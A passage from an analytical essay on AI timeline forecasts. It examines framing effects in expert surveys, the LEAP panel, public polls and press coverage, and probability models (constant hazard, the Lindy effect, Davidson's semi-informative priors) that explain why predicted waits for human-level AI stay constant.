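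In every round, respondents placed a 50% chance of FAOL more than sixty years later than a 50% chance of HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. This is very hard to justify, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job. Two features of the questionnaire may have contributed. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when the four occupations mentioned above could be automated, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

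The surveys also asked for dates in two formats, assigned at random. Half the respondents were asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as ten, twenty and forty years. A person with a clear opinion would give consistent answers either way. But in 2023, the half given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the half given periods put it 34 years away, in 2057. The fixed-period format also produced later dates in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

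This 17-year difference is larger than the well-known 13-year shift, but it does not explain the shift, because each round used both formats in equal proportions. Even the format that produced longer estimates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Changes between rounds are therefore more reliable than any single date, as long as the questionnaire stays the same and theSize of the framing effect changes little.

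Answers to questions about extinction were also inconsistent. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 47% put it at 10% or more. They asked another group for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and 51% put it at 10% or more. The second scenario is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is small and the groups were different people, but the more specific question should have produced a lower figure. The effect of wording can be much larger outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The lower estimates came from people who had first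 seen the odds of some other rare events.

Most respondents probably did not have a date in mind before taking the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and only 10.3% about its effects on society. In the 2023 round, the organisers discarded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, which would mean, for example, that HLMI or another milestone was less likely to have happened by 2050 than by 2040. If people work out their answers on the spot, repeated surveys can give the same result because successive groups share the same first impressions, rather than because a considered belief has survived years of argument.

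For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years. The same survey therefore gave estimates of 19, 24 or 93 years until human-level performance, depending on the question. The 19-year figure covers only the respondent's own area and assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

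Forecasts vary with where respondents studied as well as with question wording. In all three rounds, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019, when the expected wait was 49% shorter among those with first degrees from Asia.

### Asking the same researchers again in 2019

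Zhang and colleagues assembled their panel by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave usable answers that could be matched with their earlier ones.

In a little over three years, the panel's date for even odds of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, receding by about four years every year, and the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. The date from that year's new respondents had barely moved, but the panel was so small that the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. The panel was also not quite typical, since 14% of those who replied had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

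In 2019, by contrast, forecasts for specific milestones moved earlier. The new respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had expected it by 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language processing explain the change. Researchers could evidently respond to progress on a task they understood without changing their forecast for HLMI.

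### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A much larger panel began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies, and people who work on policy. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and had to explain their answers, so their forecasts should depend less on first impressions than those in the conference surveys.

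The experts still disagree a great deal. When they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, so about half of the spread would remain even if all the experts adopted the same central forecast.

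In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as that person.

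People often quote the year 2050 without the condition that AGI comes at all. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance of it by 2050 if it ever comes, sees an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. The experts' conditional median was 2050 and their 75% date was 2065, so interpolation puts 62.5% at about 2057. This treats the median answers as if they all came from one person, but it represents the panel's view better than 2050 does. Neither year is directly comparable with the conference survey's 2047, because HLMI includes physical work and the panel's AGI does not.

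The panel also repeated a question for the first time. In the summer of 2025, members had estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Nine months later they answered again:

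| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected level, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median date for AI to do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture, and the other 26% moved further than that in nine months. Because 15% moved up and 11% moved down, their changes partly cancelled out, and the experts' average rose by only 0.2. Opinion did gather around one answer, with the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rising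 from 38% to 53%.

Members of the public expected less from AI and hardly changed their forecasts. In the first surveys, the median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18%. The public gave AI a 22% chance of being at least as important as a technology of the millennium, compared with the experts' 32%. To check whether some members of the public had not taken the questions seriously, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress. The only question on which experts and the public clearly agreed in 2026 was whether AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. About two-thirds of each group thought it would.

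### A disputed question about rapid progress

One of the panel's most quoted figures came from a badly designed question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, the last of which resembled the predictions of AI company leaders. They then estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030, but the paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

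The pseudonymous writer titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. Asking for the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" would have come closer to measuring the chance of rapid progress, but the answer would still combine the expert's beliefs about progress and about how the panel would judge it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

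The panel's organisers corrected the wording of the paper. They defended the design, saying that they will be able to check a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They also pointed out that this was one question among many and that their main findings had other support. titotal accepts both points but doubts that all respondents understood the question, since its description ran to three and a half pages and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. If some respondents did misunderstand it, correcting the paper's wording does not make the result reliable.

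Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which forecasters on Metaculus did not expect until 2032. A respondent who expected slower progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, but may have taken the description as a hint about what counts as normal.

The 2026 AGI question has part of the same problem, because it also depends on what panellists will agree on. An expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than the one they privately expect. The question does at least require a probability.

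### Other surveys in 2025 and 2026

The journal paper on the conference surveys appeared in October 2025, but its newest answers date from October 2023. Other surveys since then have used different samples and questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who took its survey in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, twenty years earlier than the expert panel's conditional date for AGI. The definitions differ, and a survey run by a group known for expecting AI soon is also likely to attract people who share that view.

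O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They believe it is the largest survey of its kind. They wanted to know whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, reflect researchers' views.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, and 39% chose a faster one. Preferring a slower pace is not quite the same as supporting a slowdown, so the difference between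 the two results does not measure a change of opinion.

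## Predictions by the public and the press

AI researchers are a tiny share of the people with opinions about superintelligence, and most of the others hear about it from the press. Press coverage is also the best surviving record of popular predictions from the early decades. Polls that ask the public when superintelligence will arrive are much more recent.

### Shakey the robot in *Life* magazine

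The most notorious popular forecast of human-level AI appeared in the American magazine *Life*. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a visit to Shakey (misspelled in the title), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article attributed to Minsky a forecast, which he denied making, that a machine would be as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and that many of them said "give us 15 years".

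The article also gave ordinary readers most of the argument that Good had made to specialists. Researchers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory expected that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design a far more intelligent successor, and so on indefinitely. Darrach quoted Minsky as fearing that this process could get out of control and saying of the machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky argued that switching off a machine that ran a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Most of this could appear in a newspaper today, with China in place of Russia.

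It is unclear how much of the forecast Minsky made. Muehlhauser collected several accounts by people involved. Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, said that his team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything, although Darrach's article opens with Shakey rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called his own quotation "made up". But he also had a reputation for extravagant remarks. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, one of Minsky's former associates advised him to ask whether Minsky meant what he said, and not to use anything Minsky didn't say three times. Darrach may have invented the forecast, or Minsky may have said something like it without much thought.

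This matters a great deal for judging Minsky, but less for the history of popular predictions, because *Life*'s readers saw the forecast either way. They would have thought that experts expected human-level AI by about 1985. When Michie polled computer scientists two years later, their median answer was that it was about fifty years away.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Articles like Darrach's seem to have been rare. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, a word that in the 1950s often meant guided missiles.

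The researchers could search the full text of more than three million articles from the next thirty years. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about the future of AI and tick any specific hopes or fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI.

Coverage rose and fell with the field's success. It fell after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988. In the last few years of the study, the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than triple its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs also rose sharply, while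 the hope that AI would make work easier became less common.

The finding about loss of control relies on only 231 mentions in thirty years, so the single-year figures are unreliable. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers thought it expressed that fear. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the flagged paragraphs were false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't produce a rising trend, though, and they found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Reddit users may have been reacting to the same news.

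Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the surge in 2009, but they point out that it came after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California. AI researchers there had debated whether to limit work that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so to some extent the newspaper was passing on experts' worries. By 2015 it was also reporting those of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were far more famous than any AI researcher. Press coverage also grew and became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT, according to a study of newspaper headlines cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

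None of this shows when journalists or their readers expected superintelligence. A journalist can mention losing control of AI to dismiss the idea, or to discuss something a century away.

### Asking the public for a date

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. A year later, Zhang and other colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about a very similar milestone. The researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2060, more than thirty years after the public's date. Some members of the public may have answered "about 50%" because they had no idea, but the researchers gave a much lower probability for the same decade.

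The Sentience Institute, a think tank, has asked the American public about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, with more than a thousand respondents in each round. In 2023 the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Researchers surveyed that year gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. But the institute did not define any of the three terms for respondents. Many of them seem more likely to have given the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence because they didn't distinguish between the two than because they expected an extremely fast intelligence explosion.

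The survey also asked people how many years it would be until AI was sentient. The median guess in 2023 was five years, shorter than in 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis's (2026) report on the late-2024 round, suggests that such guesses are not settled expectations. Only 35% of respondents said that sentient AI was possible, 40% were not sure, and 17% thought it already existed.

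*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public and AI researchers for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI having subjective experiences, which is roughly what AIMS means by sentience. The median answer in both groups was 2050, about two decades later than the AIMS guess. When asked for probabilities, the median member of the public gave 30% by 2034 and only 60% by 2100. People who see the chance rising that slowly don't have a definite date in mind, so a small change in the question can move their answer by decades.

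| | Public | Experts or company staff | Who expects it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all economic tasks, even odds (2018 and 2019) | About 2028 | 2060 | Public |
| Human-level AI (2023, different definitions) | 2028 | 2047 | Public |
| Subjective experience, even odds (published 2025) | 2050 | 2050 | Neither |
| 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (2026) | 2037 | 2030 | Experts |
| Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (August 2026) | 39% expect it | 91% expect it | Company staff |

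The public has therefore predicted earlier dates than experts in some surveys and later dates in others. This may be partly because researchers' dates moved much earlier after ChatGPT, but the survey questions also changed. The public gave earlier dates than experts for broad milestones and later ones for specific achievements, and no survey in the table asked about both.

The last row comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 staff at Anthropic. The sample sizes are from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). People who work at an AI company are not a fair sample of AI experts, because many presumably joined expecting rapid progress and they have a financial interest in it. A Nobel-level discovery is also a lower bar than superintelligence, because a system could make one in chemistry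 and still be worse than people at most other things.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They also saw a very similar link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They differed on future progress and on how much AI currently helped them. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Part of the disagreement about 2030 may therefore come from their different experiences with AI.

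More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. The workers' answer is hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey, in which the median American gave better-than-even odds that machines would outperform people at almost all economic tasks by 2028. The public may have become more sceptical in between. A simpler explanation is that people can easily imagine a machine taking over work in general, but when they think about their own job, they remember the parts that would be hard to automate. Researchers likewise gave much later dates for automating all occupations, which they considered after thinking about particular ones, than for automating all tasks.

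People may also not notice what their answers imply. According to the Korean summary, the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, and the median result for American adults was 5.4% economic growth in 2030. That is about twice the usual US rate, though far below the 17.1% implied by the staff's answers.

### Expecting superintelligence and fearing it

Most polls about AI measure how people feel about it rather than what they expect. In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*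 reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These figures are not forecasts of superintelligence. One respondent quoted by Fortune, a truck driver in Minnesota, was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. That would take only a competent driving system. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, then said he didn't know where AI was going to land. Job loss was also the most common fear in a much larger survey, Anthropic's late 2025 poll of 51,993 Americans. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 64% worried that AI would eliminate jobs. The most popular hope, chosen by 48%, was that AI would cure diseases such as cancer.

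People can also want to ban a technology without expecting it soon. In 2023, 63% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. These trends depend on using the same kind of sample each time. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and only 57% supported the ban on sentient AI. A pollster who switched to Prolific that year would have reported falling support. The Prolific sample had more experience with AI, but neither this nor the measured demographic differences explained most of the gap.

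Experts have remained more hopeful about AI than the public, although the two groups have switched places on which expects it sooner. In 2018, more Americans thought that high-level machine intelligence would be harmful than thought it would be beneficial, while machine-learning researchers gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome than to an extremely bad one. The expert panel's 2026 results also showed that experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the United States. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, described a similar gulf between the public and AI experts in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. The two groups may now be closer on the speed of development, since more than half of the AI researchers in one recent survey also favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

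### Whether the public follows events or experts

Press coverage clearly responds to events, shrinking when the field was failing and growing when it succeeded. The fear of losing control also spread after well-known people began to voice it. Events have less effect on the dates the public predicts. The public's 2018 forecast was already very early, and it can't have come from ChatGPT, which was released four years later, or from researchers, who were then predicting 2060. Films and decades of confident headlines seem a likelier source, though no survey has tested this.

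Some evidence suggests that events change the public's predicted dates. In the AIMS survey, the predicted time until sentient AI became shorter between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But when the expert panel repeated its question about how important AI would be by 2040, the public's average answer hardly changed over nine months of rapid progress, while the experts' average rose.

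It is unclear whether people would notice if their forecasts failed. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected AGI by 2025. That year has passed, but the respondents had no definition of AGI, so some may believe they were right.

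## When an unchanging forecast is rational

If forecasters in 1970 and 2010 both said that human-level AI was thirty years away, AI Impacts would treat the similarity as some evidence that people do not base their predictions on information about the world, which changed in those forty years. The group considers this evidence weaker than it looks, because under some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive, the predicted wait stays the same as time passes. Probability theory shows which beliefs these are and what else follows from them.

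### A constant chance per year

The hazard rate of an event is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a radioactive atom, the hazard rate is the same however old the atom is. If the rate is *λ*, the chance that the event has still not happened after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

and the median wait is ln 2 / *λ*, or about 0.69 / *λ*. A median wait of twenty years therefore needs a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year. Someone who believed in 1956 that AI had this hazard rate should have said "twenty years". If there was still no AI in 1976, they should have said "twenty years" again, and the same in 1996. Their predicted date would move a year later every year, exactly as in the old joke, without any mistake in their reasoning.

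This defence gets weaker with each failed forecast. If the median wait is always twenty years, the chance of sixty years passing without the event is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. The forecaster could still be right, but lower hazard rates explain the wait better. With a median of a hundred years, the chance would be 66%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after those sixty years, favour the slower one by about five to one. To keep saying "twenty years", a forecaster must have been certain of the 3.5% annual rate from the start, and it is hard to see what could justify that certainty when nobody knew how to build the machine.

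### An unknown hazard rate

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out what happens when an event's hazard rate is constant but unknown. The title refers to the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have lasted. Each year without the event makes the higher rates less likely, so the observer expects a longer wait even though the process has not changed.

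A convenient way to describe uncertainty about the rate is a gamma distribution, which has a shape *k* and a rate *b*. After *t* years without the event, the shape is still *k* but *b* has become *b* + *t*, and the median wait is

(*b* + *t*)(2^(1/*k*) − 1).

Suppose two forecasters both start with a median of twenty years, one with *k* = 1 and *b* = 20, the other with *k* = 4 and *b* = 106. If sixty years pass without superintelligence, the first forecaster's median should be eighty years from then, and the second's about thirty-one.

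The number *k* expresses how firmly the forecaster believed in a particular hazard rate at the outset. It is roughly as if they had already watched similar projects for *b* years and seen *k* of them succeed. The first forecaster starts with the equivalent of one success in 20 years, which sixty years of failure outweigh. The second starts with the equivalent of four in 106 years, so the same sixty years change the estimate much less. As *k* gets very large, the forecaster becomes certain of the rate and the wait stops growing, as with the radioactive atom.

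A forecaster who expects AI around a particular date should instead predict a shorter wait as that date approaches. Suppose someone in 1956 expects AI in 1976, give or take five years (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five). If AI has not arrived, they should predict a wait of ten years in 1966 and between three and four in 1976. The blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012) compares the three patterns to people, atoms and technologies. An older person has fewer years left on average, an atom's expected remaining life never changes, and the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue.

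| Belief at the start | Median wait at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years | Initial chance of waiting over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite date, give or take 5 years | 20 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Practically zero |
| Known constant hazard | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Unknown hazard, *k* = 4 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 31 | 17% |
| Unknown hazard, *k* = 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 25% |

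The forecast in the first row becomes absurd, because the forecaster grows ever more confident that AI will arrive within months. A real forecaster would decide long before reaching that point that their original belief was wrong.

Two conditions limit how far the growing wait can go. First, the forecaster must take very low hazard rates seriously. Someone sure that the rate is at least 1% a year can never rationally reach a median wait of more than 69 years, however long nothing happens. Second, and more important for AI, the true hazard must not rise too fast. Ord shows that the wait can keep growing if the hazard rises no faster than a power of time, such as its square or cube, but not if it rises exponentially. Computing power did grow exponentially, so a forecaster who thought the yearly chance of success was proportional to it could not rationally keep predicting success the same number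 of years away. A forecaster who thought each *doubling* of computing power brought the same chance could, because the doublings came at a fairly steady pace.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and has since learned each year only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used, and that AGI does not exist yet. He then estimates what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being developed by 2036.

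Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the next 16. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Because the rule is far too optimistic at the start, it is still too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

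Davidson's solution is to choose a sensible chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*k*).

Davidson's *k*, the number of virtual successes, plays the same role as the shape *k* above. Davidson chooses it by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose the first-year chance of success is 1 in 100 and a century of research then fails. With *k* = 0.1, the annual chance falls to 1 in 1,100, which seems too large an update. With *k* = 10, it falls only to 1 in 110, which seems too small. With *k* = 1, it halves to 1 in 200. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

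The first-year chance matters much more and is harder to estimate. Davidson looked at four kinds of comparable achievement. For example, eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable conjectures each year. Davidson calls all these comparisons fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

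At 1 in 300 and *k* = 1, the median wait was 299 years in 1956 and 363 years in 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The chance rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, because both were growing unusually fast. Davidson combined these versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

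These numbers undermine the common sceptical argument that AI must be far off because people have tried for so long and failed. A forecaster who expected the project to take centuries has learned very little from six decades of failure. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 very unlikely on these grounds must have thought it extremely hard before the research began. Early optimists should have changed their views much more. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1 in 20 chance of success in the first year, which implies a median wait of about twenty years. By 2020 they should have put the chance that it was impossible at 52%. For someone who started with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, that figure should have risen only to 23%.

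The usual criticism is that research does not consist of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, called the approach useless, objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability is informative about later trials. The simple model's assumption that AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year is certainly unrealistic. Davidson tested the effect of this assumption by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers have to complete in order. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. The two models give similar results because neither contains any information about how many steps remain.

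That answer addresses the model's shape better than its inputs. The first-year chance is a judgement based on loose analogies, and raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the time-based estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to 9%. The report is more useful for working out how much a given forecaster should have changed their mind than for choosing a forecast.

### The forecasts up to 2012

The individual statements made before 2012 fit a known constant hazard and *k* = 4 about equally well. They do not fit a definite date, because the typical predicted wait did not shrink over the decades. They also do not fit *k* = 1, under which forecasters who began at twenty years would have ended up at about eighty. The early statements predicted somewhat shorter waits than the later ones, as expected if *k* = 4, but only six date from before 1980, too few to distinguish a steady twenty years from a slow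 rise to thirty-one.

As a group, then, forecasters behaved as if they had been fairly sure of the hazard rate from the beginning. That is consistent but hard to justify. A better defence is that later forecasters had reason to ignore the early failures. Davidson considers counting failures only from about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. On that view, nobody had made a serious attempt before then, so a forecaster in 2010 had only ten years of failure to explain. But every generation can say this about the one before, and if each discards the earlier failures, no amount of failure will ever count as evidence.

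The models are easier to apply to one person than to a group whose members change. Good's 1959 guess covered only 1972 to 1989, so he had a fairly definite date in mind. By 1970 he should still have expected the machine in about 1979 or 1980, roughly ten years away, but he predicted 24 years. The passage of eleven years does not explain the difference, though it may be explained by his predicting a more powerful machine by then.

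Muehlhauser's beliefs would justify forecasting a constant distance to HLMI. In 2016 he gave a 70% chance that HLMI was between 10 and 120 years away. If he split the remaining 30% equally between earlier and later dates, a constant hazard of about 1.6% a year matches his range almost exactly. He could then have repeated the same range in 2020 without inconsistency, if he had learned nothing except that HLMI had not yet arrived. But he also called the estimate unstable, which suggests he was not certain of the hazard rate.

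### The surveys from 2016 to 2023

If a survey collects dates for several probabilities, its answers can be used to predict how the forecast should change. Under a constant hazard, the wait for a 10% chance is about 15% of the wait for a 50% chance. If people have a definite date in mind, the two waits are much closer together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, a ratio of 20%. For full automation of labour, the waits were 20 and 122 years, a ratio of 16%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the HLMI dates were 2027 and 2047, about 4 and 24 years away, a ratio of 17%. All three ratios are close to the 15% expected under a constant hazard.

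The combined forecast is an average over people who disagree, so it can look like a constant hazard, with the same chance of AI arriving each year if it hasn't already, even if the typical researcher doesn't think of AI that way. People who each have a different definite date in mind can together produce the same curve. Muehlhauser reports that the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave median dates of 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Under a constant hazard with even odds by 2050, the 90% date would have been around 2136. Many individual experts may therefore hold beliefs that imply a shorter remaining wait as the years pass, even though the group's average does not.

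Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI stayed at about 2060, so the forecast wait became shorter. This would be expected if researchers had a definite date in mind, but the combined 2016 forecast implied that the median should move later if HLMI didn't arrive. Interpolating between its 10% and 50% points puts about 6% of the probability before 2022. Once those years have passed without HLMI, that 6% has to move to later years, which shifts the median from 2061 to about 2065. The actual answer in 2022 was 2060. Researchers may have seen enough encouraging progress to cancel out the delay, in which case the date stayed stable because two opposite changes offset each other. However, different people answered the two surveys, and a five-year gap could easily be noise.

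The panel that Zhang and colleagues questioned in both 2016 and 2019 moved the other way, lengthening its expected wait from 46 years to 57. With an unknown hazard, the wait should grow, but not this fast if the clock started in 1956. Sixty years had already passed by 2016, so three more uneventful years could lengthen the median wait by at most 3/60, or 5%, whatever the values of *k* and *b*. That is an increase from 46 years to about 48. Starting the clock in 2012, around the time neural networks began to succeed, would allow a much larger increase. But the panel was small, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

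None of the three patterns can explain why the median date moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, nor can any model in which forecasters learn only that the event has not happened yet. That information removes probability from the years that have passed and spreads it over the years to come, so it can leave the median date unchanged or push it later, but never make it earlier. Forecasters whose dates move earlier must have learned something else or changed their minds about the old evidence, so the 2023 forecast was not simply repeated out of habit.

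### When progress becomes informative

In all of these models, the forecaster checks once a year whether AGI exists but ignores what current AI systems can do. The models therefore justify always predicting that AGI is the same number of years away only if visible progress doesn't indicate how much remains. That was a defensible view for much of the period before 2012. Chess programs, for example, improved steadily, but nobody knew how much closer those improvements brought human-level AI.

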